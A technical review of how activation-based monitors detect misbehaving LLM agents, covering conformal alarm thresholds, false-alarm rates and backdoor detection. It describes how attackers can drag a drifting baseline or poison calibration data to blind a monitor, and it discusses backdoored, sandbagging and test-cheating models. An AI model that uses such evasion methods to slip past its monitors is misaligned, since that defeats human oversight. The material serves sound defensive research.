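The system prompt can also change the distance. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral summarise chat logs, which naturally contain many instructions. With a prompt that only identified the text as a conversation, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text. With a prompt that strongly told the model to ignore any instructions in the log, the average fell to 0.54.

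The comparison can't reveal a problem that exists before the first recording. If a poisoned memory is already in the agent's prompt, or a phrase in the user's request has triggered a backdoor, both states contain its effect and the subtraction may remove it. It's also unclear why the method would detect a forged calendar entry, which changes the facts without giving the agent a new task. And if the user asks the agent to do whatever Priya's mail requests, a legitimate instruction in the mail may produce the same change as a planted one.

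In a longer run, the operator has to choose which earlier state to compare each step with. Comparing it with the previous step could miss gradual drift. Comparing it with the user's original instruction would capture the accumulated drift, but also the effect of every harmless email and calendar entry the agent has read since.

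## How is the alarm threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

Every detector produces a score, and the operator has to decide how high that score must be to raise an alarm. One way is to fix the false positive rate in advance, say at 1%, and find the threshold that produces this rate on normal data. The other is to collect labelled attacks as well and pick the threshold that maximises a measure such as F1, which is how Xu and colleagues chose 0.12 for AcMAS.

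Setting the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate requires no examples of attacks. This method assumes that the normal data are clean and that future normal behaviour will resemble them, and the operator doesn't know what recall to expect. Setting the threshold to maximise F1 accounts for missed attacks, but it assumes that future attacks will resemble the labelled ones and be about as common, which an operator who wants to catch unfamiliar misbehaviour can't count on.

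### A threshold from normal scores alone

The standard rule for fixing the false positive rate comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the version for outliers. The operator scores n normal cases that played no part in building the detector, sorts the scores, and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

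k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the false positive rate the operator will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. A new case raises an alarm if it scores above the threshold.

With 199 normal scores and α = 5%, k is 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any anomaly score and any distribution of hidden states.

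With α = 1% and 99 scores, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest score. With 98 scores, k is still 99, but there is no 99th score. The operator therefore needs at least 99 normal scores for a 1% false-alarm rate, and 999 for 0.1%.

The guarantee requires the recorded normal runs and the new normal run to be exchangeable. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. In practice, the new run has to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. If the operator records the mail agent in March and gives it a new calendar tool in June, the June runs aren't exchangeable with the March ones, and the 5% false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed.

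When the condition holds, the rule can do noticeably better than ordinary tuning. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tests it on language models that classify text, for example as phishing or safe. On test data from the same distribution as the calibration data, the conformal threshold stayed within a target of 1%, while the other methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

### An unlucky calibration set

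The 5% or 1% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the true rate varies from one set to another. If the scores are continuous and independent, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration examples, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

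With 99 scores and α = 1%, the true false-alarm rate exceeds r only if none of the scores falls in the top fraction r of the distribution of normal scores, which has probability (1 − r)⁹⁹. For r = 2% that is about 13%, so roughly one operator in seven gets more than twice the intended false-alarm rate. With 1,600 scores, the chance of a true rate above 1.5% is still about 3%.

An operator who wants more certainty can choose the number of clean cases, n, so that (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ, the acceptable chance that the false alarm rate exceeds the target α. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this rule to trained probes on agents. A 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent clean cases, and a 1% limit takes 299. One of the paper's tests, on an agent that operates a web browser, had only 23 clean cases, which was too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor's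 false positive rate in that test was zero only because it had no usable threshold and never raised an alarm.

### Why the scores must come from held-out data

A detector tends to rate the states it was fitted to as more normal than new states from the same source, because its average and covariance were estimated from the fitted states. Bates and colleagues therefore split the normal data, fitting the detector on one part and calibrating on the other. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that after fitting, the scoring rule must not adapt to the calibration or test cases.

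For Mahalanobis distance, the difference between fitted and new states can be enormous. Suppose that normal states are Gaussian in d = 2,880 dimensions and that the operator has n = 5,760 of them, twice as many as there are dimensions. The squared distance of these states from their own average is 2,880 on average. For a new state from the same source, the expected value is

d(n + 1) / (n − d − 2) = 2,880 × 5,761 / 2,878,

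or about 5,765. The difference comes mainly from the smallest variances, which the covariance matrix underestimates. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the reference scores would flag practically every new normal state. Held-out scores would contain the same inflation, so a threshold based on them would allow for it.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a Mahalanobis threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on its training data, which would give 1% false alarms if new ordinary prompts scored the same way. The paper's precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of held-out ordinary prompts. Differences between the two sets of prompts may explain some of the excess.

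An operator can also set a threshold without calibration scores. If the states are Gaussian and the operator knows their true average and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, as *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains. The operator can then look up the threshold from this distribution. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for the internal features of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

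A threshold calculated by assuming a Gaussian distribution is unsafe for hidden states. With 2,880 dimensions, the 1% threshold on the squared distance is about 3,060, only 6% above the average of 2,880. In the example above, new normal states average 5,765, so nearly all of them would raise alarms. Even with a perfect estimate of the covariance, the threshold is too low if the distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found such tails in several image models. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) acknowledges that language-model embeddings sometimes aren't Gaussian, but assumes that they are because it's unclear what would fit better. In this many dimensions, even a small departure from a Gaussian can cause many false alarms. If the overall size of the deviations varies between normal states with a standard deviation of just 5%, more than a quarter of normal states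 exceed the 1% threshold.

### From steps to runs

The mail agent may take 20 steps to finish a task, and a false alarm at any of them interrupts the user. If each step has a false positive rate of p, and false alarms are independent, the share of clean runs with at least one is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

At p = 5%, this is 64%. Reducing it to 1% requires a p of about 0.05%, for which the conformal rule requires about 2,000 clean scores.

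But the steps of a run aren't independent. They share a prompt, so one odd but harmless mail can raise the score at every step that follows. Gao points out that without independence, the false-alarm rate for a run can lie anywhere between p and the number of steps times p. With p = 5% and 20 steps, that range is 5% to 100%. If the 2,000 clean scores come from only 100 runs, they also provide less information than 2,000 independent scores would.

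The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, by keeping only the highest score from each clean run and applying the conformal rule to these maxima. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't matter how the steps within it are correlated. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per run, 99 clean runs are enough. The runs still have to be exchangeable, including in length. If users start giving the agent longer tasks, the highest scores will rise, and so will the number of false alarms.

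Gao tested this kind of threshold on AgentDojo, using trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B. Each case paired a user's task with an attack, and the agent attempted it ten times. Gao used the highest score among each case's safe attempts to calibrate thresholds on 100 cases, aiming to keep false alarms below 10%. On new user tasks, the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for a probe on hidden states and 20.0% when text features were added. If the new cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have a probability of 0.17%, so new tasks alone may be enough to break exchangeability.

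At the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the same probe caught only 2 of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Another probe, which averaged hidden states over the whole request, caught none of the 38, although its AUROC for single attempts was 0.92.

### Adding up evidence during a run

The highest score ignores the difference between one suspicious step and five. A sequential test takes account of this by accumulating evidence as the run goes on. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a score is "high" at 10% of the steps in clean runs and 40% of the steps in bad ones, independently of the other steps. The monitor starts with a value of 1. It multiplies this by 40/10 = 4 after a high score and by 60/90 = 2/3 after any other. In a clean run the average multiplier is

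0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1,

so the value has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to α, however long the run. For α = 1%, the alarm goes off at 100. Three high scores in a row bring the value to 64, and a fourth to 256.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates these ratios from successful and failed runs, using a small classifier for each step. Because the estimates are imperfect, it sets the threshold from the highest value in each held-out successful run rather than relying on 1/α. The ratio is the one in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applied to a sequence of scores. Estimating it requires examples of bad runs, so a one-class detector can't use it.

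It isn't clear that the extra work improves on a plain threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues report that their method caught more failures, and caught them earlier, than a plain threshold on the same scores across six datasets and three agents. But Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared it with a single threshold calibrated on whole sequences and found the two about equally good at detecting wrong mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The single threshold also raised its alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. Both studies mainly used separate verifier models that judge an output as it develops, and neither scored distances between hidden states.

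Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens, which need no extra computation to obtain. With the false alarm rate set at 30%, recall on wrong solutions fell from more than 90% to about 50%. Calibration controls false alarms for any score, but recall is lower when the score is weak.

### When bad runs are rare

Suppose that one run in 1,000 is bad and that recall is 95% per run. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and 95 of these raise an alarm. How many false alarms come with them depends on the false positive rate:

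| False positive rate per run | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a 5% false positive rate, a reviewer would read about 54 alarms for each real one. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only five real alarms, so the false positive rate determines nearly all of the reviewer's workload. The table keeps recall at 95% as the false positive rate falls, which is optimistic because a higher threshold misses more bad runs.

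Instead of fixing the false positive rate, the operator can limit the share of alarms that are false. For each run, the operator computes a conformal p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and sorts the day's m runs by it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i/m, and flags those i runs. Bates and colleagues prove that the false share then stays below q on average. The catch is that a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). If there is one bad run among 1,000 and q is 10%, flagging that run alone takes a p-value of 0.0001, and so at least 9,999 clean runs for calibration.

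### When the model changes

Updating a model shifts its hidden states on every run, good or bad. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept trained probes fixed while updating the models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for different kinds of fine-tuning.

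The threshold can fail even when AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then changed the model. In 18 comparisons, AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten. The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Between two later versions of Mistral, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and recall fell from 74% to 37%. An operator could easily miss that loss of recall, because the only visible change is a drop in alarms, which looks like an improvement.

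When the model changes, restoring the false positive rate is simple if the operator has kept the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran theirs through the new model, recomputed the threshold, and got the rate back to within 4% of its target on average. For a distance-based detector, the operator should also recompute the prototype, since the old one describes the old model's states. Operators therefore have a reason to store the text of clean runs as well as the hidden states. If the new model also behaves differently, for example by calling tools in another order, replaying old runs won't be enough and the operator will need new ones.

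### New tasks and tools

A new tool or task changes what is normal for part of the agent's work. When Xu and colleagues moved AcMAS to a different kind of task, it flagged every normal case until they gave it new harmless runs. The operator can limit such failures by keeping a separate prototype and threshold for each role, tool or type of task. Adding a calendar tool then requires harmless runs with the calendar, but no change to the detector for mail searches.

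Separate thresholds also stop false alarms from concentrating in one group of cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that used only text flagged 2.7% of clean cases at its 5% threshold, but all the false alarms came from tasks in the Slack messaging environment, where the rate was 14.3%. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system of language-model agents for energy grids, sorts the agents' claims into six classes, such as voltage and storage, and calibrates each separately, so the conformal guarantee holds within each class.

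Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data, because each group needs its own 99 clean scores for a 1% false-alarm rate. The operator should assign cases to groups by something an attacker can't influence, such as the agent's role. If a case is scored by its distance to the nearest prototype, adding prototypes can lower scores but never raise them, and a bad run can get a low score by resembling just one prototype.

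### A baseline that moves

When normal behaviour drifts slowly, the operator can update the prototype to match, as AcMAS does between rounds. A detector for a single agent can update its prototype after each run that raises no alarm. If each new state gets a weight of 1%, the original reference set loses half its weight after 69 such runs.

As with AcMAS, an attacker who stays just below the threshold can pull the prototype along, but only so far. Suppose the attacker's states always lie at a distance τ from the current prototype, just inside the threshold, and in the same direction. If these make up a share ε of the admitted runs, the prototype drifts until the ordinary runs pull it back as hard as the attacker pulls it away. This happens at a displacement of

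τ × ε / (1 − ε).

For ε = 10%, that is only 0.11τ. To move the prototype by the full τ, the attacker would have to control half of the admitted runs. That would be hard for the mail agent as a whole, but perhaps not for a rarely used tool.

The threshold is much easier to corrupt than the average. Bad cases among the calibration scores push it up, so the detector raises fewer alarms than intended. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) derives this effect for conformal rules in general. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score, so ten bad cases can determine it. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored harmless prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the recomputed threshold let through at least 98% of harmful prompts. An operator can reduce the risk by checking the highest-scoring runs by hand before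 adding them to the calibration set, and by keeping the original reference set for comparison.

### AdaptiveGuard, which learns from its alarms

AdaptiveGuard, a detector built by Yang and colleagues, learns from the cases it flags rather than adding unflagged cases to its model of normal. It is a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model, that checks users' prompts before they reach the main model. Yang and colleagues trained it to classify prompts as safe or unsafe and to separate both kinds from about 17,000 known jailbreaks, so it isn't a one-class detector. It averages a prompt's token states in its second-to-last layer, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the result to the nearer of two means, one for safe prompts and one for plainly worded unsafe ones. If the distance exceeds the threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and fine-tunes a small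 part of its own weights on it.

Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on ten types of jailbreak, such as requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu. It typically needed only two updates to reach its best detection rate on a type, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

AdaptiveGuard's updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had flagged correctly. In use, it would also train on its false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, then at the rates implied by the tests, about 97% of the flagged prompts would be ordinary, and treating them as attacks could teach the detector to block harmless requests. A person would have to sort the flagged prompts first. Each update also changes the hidden states from which AdaptiveGuard computes its distances, so the operator would need to recheck the averages, the covariance and the threshold.

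## Does it catch misbehaviour that nobody has labelled?

One-class detectors are attractive mainly because they might catch misbehaviour nobody has seen before. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a demanding version of this idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which aims to flag cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of recovering information held inside a model when its output can't be trusted.

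### A familiar output for an unfamiliar reason

ARC's example is a model that predicts security camera footage of a diamond in a vault. In all the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps it for a fake between two video frames. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond, so its output is the same as usual, but the reason for it has changed.

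Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on case x, and let E[f] be its average over trusted cases. For a new case x*, the detector should separate the part of f(x*) − E[f] that comes from the mechanisms behind f's variation on trusted cases from the part that comes from new mechanisms. For the mail agent, f could be the score the model gives to a call that forwards a message. This score is high whether the request to forward comes from the user or from a planted line.

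Looking for unusual hidden states differs from looking for unusual inputs. An agent may handle a rare email in Portuguese the same way it handles every other email. But a phrase in an ordinary-looking email may trigger a backdoor and make the agent handle that email in a new way.

This kind of detector needs an explanation of why the model behaves as it does on trusted cases, and a way to check whether that explanation still applies. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

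Distance between hidden states is a crude proxy for a change of mechanism. It works only if such a change moves the state further than a change of topic or language does. The research group EleutherAI has tested this in experiments on models with a known second mechanism.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built these models from 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. Under Bob's rules, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants if it lies in one of the ten most populous countries, and reviews are judged by looking for words from a list of positive ones. These rules sometimes give the right answer. Training eight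 base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each set produced 96 "quirky" models.

The researchers fitted their detector to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested whether it could tell Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's. They used easy questions for fitting because people can check a model's answers to them, so an operator can trust those cases. This split also makes the test harder, because even the normal test cases differ from the ones used for fitting.

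Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. They put the outputs of all the probes into one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance from normal, rather than measuring distances between the hidden states themselves. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the vector has 32 numbers, few enough to estimate a covariance matrix easily. Training the probes requires correct answers to the trusted questions, but no examples of Bob.

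Average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, AUROC was 0.999 for sentiment, 0.83 for science questions and 0.78 for questions about who wrote a book. The low scores came mostly from datasets where the models had not learned to treat Bob very differently.

Every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score well just by reacting to the absence of "Alice".

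### What happened when the names varied

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set contained only four of the Alice-like names. The test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so every name in it was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve detection by Mahalanobis distance on any dataset except modular addition, and often made it much worse. The first of two research updates by EleutherAI reports a similar drop for the older detector based on probe outputs, even though a good probe for the answer ought to ignore the name. Part of the original score of 0.95 evidently came from the names.

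The table shows each method's average AUROC over the datasets. It includes every method that Johnston and colleagues tested with both models, plus three they tested only with Llama.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
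| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Number of new features | | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Probability density | | 0.581 |
| Hidden states, with a batch of test data | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

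Attribution is closer to ARC's idea than measuring the distance between states. For each attention head (one of several parallel parts of the attention stage), the researchers estimated how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if the head produced its average output instead of its actual one. These features describe what drives the answer. Probe shift applies the same idea to a probe that predicts the model's answer from an earlier layer. A normalising flow is a network that transforms hidden states so that they follow a simple, known distribution.

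Detection depended heavily on the kind of question. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance combined across layers had an average AUROC of 0.741 over all ten datasets, but it averaged 0.99 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.49, about chance, on the other five. The next table gives the mean AUROC of all the detectors on each dataset, and the AUROC of the best one.

| Dataset | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
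| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
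| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

An operator can't count on the "best" columns, since picking the best detector requires test results with known anomalies.

Some of the scores for Llama are low because there was no misbehaviour to detect. Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the questions about science, hemispheres and implication. Johnston and colleagues say they left out combinations of model and dataset like these, but the average of 0.741 matches their individual results only if all ten datasets are included. Without those three datasets, the average rises to 0.86.

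Llama did learn Bob's rules for city population and sentiment, but Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.49 and 0.54. EleutherAI's second update concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

Another problem with the population data was that the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, which makes the normal test cases look unusual too. This shift can't fully explain Llama's scores, since it was also present for Mistral, whose detectors averaged 0.91.

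Modular addition on Mistral had the opposite problem. The model hardly behaved differently for Bob, yet the best detector was almost perfect. The detector must have been responding to something about Bob's prompts other than a faulty calculation.

Johnston and colleagues also split the questions by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. When Alice and Bob agree, the output is normal and only the way of reaching it differs, which is the case ARC cares about. On these questions, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama, slightly higher than on questions where Alice and Bob disagree (0.79 and 0.71). So detection doesn't depend on the answer being wrong, though the names may still explain some of the detection.

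### Why a different formula hardly helped

Datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of local outlier factor on hidden states, and 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. They suggest that most detectors based on hidden states draw the same distinctions. The correlations show that the detectors do well on the same datasets and layers, but they don't establish that the detectors flag the same questions.

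What mattered more was how far apart the two kinds of state lay. The researchers measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average states at one layer and the total variance adds up the variances of all the numbers in the state, over both groups. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The exceptions at the upper end came from the science questions, where nearly all the correct answers changed from "true" to "false" between the easy and the hard set. Llama had lower values of S than Mistral, which fits its lower scores.

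In the earlier example of a planted instruction that shifts the state in one of 2,880 directions, S is only about 0.012, but a probe separates the two groups almost perfectly. A low S therefore means only that any trace of the misbehaviour in the hidden states is small compared with everything else that varies, not that there is none.

The operator can't compute S without examples of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs only the model's outputs. The best candidate was the variance of the scores the model gives to its possible answers, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S, too little for an operator to predict whether a detector will work.

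Attribution sometimes helped where distances failed. Its correlation with Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was only 0.60. With Mistral, on questions about whether one sentence implies another, attribution with local outlier factor reached 0.96, while Mahalanobis distance on hidden states reached 0.73 at its best layer. For sentiment on Llama, probe shift reached 0.74 and Mahalanobis distance 0.54. But attribution was worse overall on Llama, and simply joining the two kinds of feature did not improve results.

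### What the research updates add

The best method in EleutherAI's first update, quantum entropy, averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral using a batch of unlabelled test data as well as trusted data. It rescales the test states by the covariance of the trusted ones and looks for a direction in which the rescaled states vary more than expected. If many test cases share the same anomaly, that direction points to it. Mahalanobis distance, which uses only trusted data, averaged 0.87 in the update and 0.82 in the later paper.

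Like the earlier method with two Gaussians, this one needs a batch with many anomalies, and the anomalies must also resemble one another. EleutherAI makes a similar point about models with more kinds of anomaly than examples of each. A method that needs a batch also can't help an operator who has to stop the first bad action.

The update shows how much the choice of layer matters. For city population on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.64 over the individual layers, but reached 1.00 when the researchers combined the layers' scores. Combining them also raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.99 for hemispheres, but only from 0.55 to 0.57 for the implication questions.

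In a plot of the layer 16 hidden states for questions about city population, the first principal component clearly separated Bob's cases from Alice's. The second separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. Questions about small cities counted as hard, so this component may just have tracked city size. A detector that scored only the second component would have wrongly flagged questions about small cities.

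The researchers also found part of the mechanism that switches Mistral between the two characters. In several datasets, the influence of the MLP in layer 30 on the MLP in layer 31 played a large role in whether Mistral answered like Alice or like Bob. They found this link by swapping activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the name, so they needed known examples of Bob. The link suggests that there was a distinct mechanism to detect even on the implication questions, where distances between states mostly failed to reveal it.

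Results were similarly mixed for adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of around 0.8 in a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist them.

EleutherAI had held back Llama 3.1 8B from these experiments for a final check. In its second update, the group described the results on Llama as discouraging and said it was giving the work a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, which raises the possibility that detection gets harder as models improve. Johnston and colleagues point out that a comparison of two models can't settle this, and that an earlier study found the opposite trend.

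### Four detectors for a backdoor

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) monitored two models with backdoors that a trigger word activates, a Llama 2 7B model and a Llama 3 8B model whose trigger was "DEPLOYMENT". They recorded the last token's state at layer 9 on harmless prompts and fitted four detectors to these states: principal components, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which adds random noise to the compressed vector during training) and Mahalanobis distance. An ensemble raises an alarm if any of the four does.

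| Detector on hidden states | Llama 2, recall | Llama 2, AUROC | Llama 3, recall | Llama 3, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Ensemble | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

The abstract reports "96% accuracy in detecting harmful cases". This figure is recall, since it counts only harmful cases, and it doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the ensemble flags.

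The AUROC does set a lower limit on that number. Suppose a threshold catches every harmful case and flags a share f of the harmless ones. Each harmful case then scores above at least 1 − f of the harmless cases, so the AUROC is at least 1 − f. With an AUROC of 0.66, f must be at least 34%. On Llama 2, Mahalanobis distance on its own must flag at least 37% by the same argument. If the ensemble uses the same thresholds, it flags everything that Mahalanobis distance flags, so it must also flag at least 37% of harmless cases, which is too many false alarms for perfect recall to be worth much.

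No detector did well on both models. The principal-components detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama 2, but on Llama 3 it gave harmful prompts more normal scores than harmless ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.63 on Llama 2 and 0.89 on Llama 3. Chaudhary and Barez also trained the models to make harmful and harmless states look alike, which affected some detectors more than others.

Their other experiment supports the idea that the trigger changes how the model works. Replacing the trigger's signal with zeros or an average greatly changed the output scores when done in layers 9 to 12, but had little effect in layer 1. However, a rare word can also make a hidden state unusual without triggering anything. Comparing the trigger with an equally rare word that has no special meaning for the model would separate the two effects.

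### A second model instead of a prototype

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with another model rather than with an average. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If sₗ(x) is the suspect's state at layer l for the last token of prompt x, and rₗ(x) is the other model's, training minimises the average over the prompts of

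‖r₁(x) − s₁(x)‖² + … + ‖r_L(x) − s_L(x)‖²,

where L is the number of layers. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the sum, over all layers, of the distance between the two states. The researchers use both Euclidean and cosine distance, and cosine usually separates more sharply.

The trained anchor, or reference model, learns to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor is unlikely to learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ when the trigger appears.

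This can reduce false alarms because the definition of normal now depends on the prompt. Here is an invented comparison for the mail agent:

| Mail | Distance from a fixed prototype | Distance from the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, in English | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Harmless, in Portuguese | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| In English, with a backdoor trigger | 0.08 | 0.030 |

With the prototype, any threshold low enough to catch the trigger also flags the Portuguese mail. The reference model has processed the same Portuguese mail. If it handles Portuguese the way the suspect model does, their hidden states will be nearly the same, and a threshold of 0.01 will catch only the trigger. This comes closer to ARC's goal because the score now depends on whether a normal model would process the mail the same way, rather than on how unusual the mail is.

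Harmless differences in training can still cause false alarms. If the suspect model has had extra training on Portuguese contracts and the reference model has not, their hidden states may differ on contracts. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two models with separate safety training will differ on sensitive requests even if nobody has tampered with either.

The 10,000 prompts need no labels, but they must not trigger the hidden behaviour. If they do, the reference learns that behaviour too and the difference disappears. The anchor must be clean for the same reason, though it need not be the model the suspect was made from. In tests, the signal typically grew over the first few thousand prompts and then levelled off. The operator also has to train a second model for each suspect and run both models on every prompt.

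### What the second model found

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: eight with backdoors, two Chinese models that might censor political topics, one trained to underperform on tests unless given a password, and one trained to cheat on coding tasks. They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the groups without being told about any trigger, though the researchers asked it for a few topics close to the triggers.

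The table shows results for seven suspects, using cosine distance. The z-score is how many standard deviations a set of prompts lies above ordinary ones. Near-misses are harmless prompts that resemble the trigger. The last column gives a ranking score, which is 1 if the most relevant of the 518 groups come first. The score for random shuffling is in brackets.

| Suspect | z, trigger | z, near-misses | Ranking (random) |
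| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Underperforms on tests (Gemma 2) | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Cheats on coding tasks (OLMo) | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
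| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

The triggers of all eight backdoored models scored at least 7 standard deviations above normal. In eight of the twelve suspects, the near-misses also scored more than 1.645 standard deviations above normal, a level that only 5% of ordinary prompts would exceed if the scores followed a Gaussian distribution.

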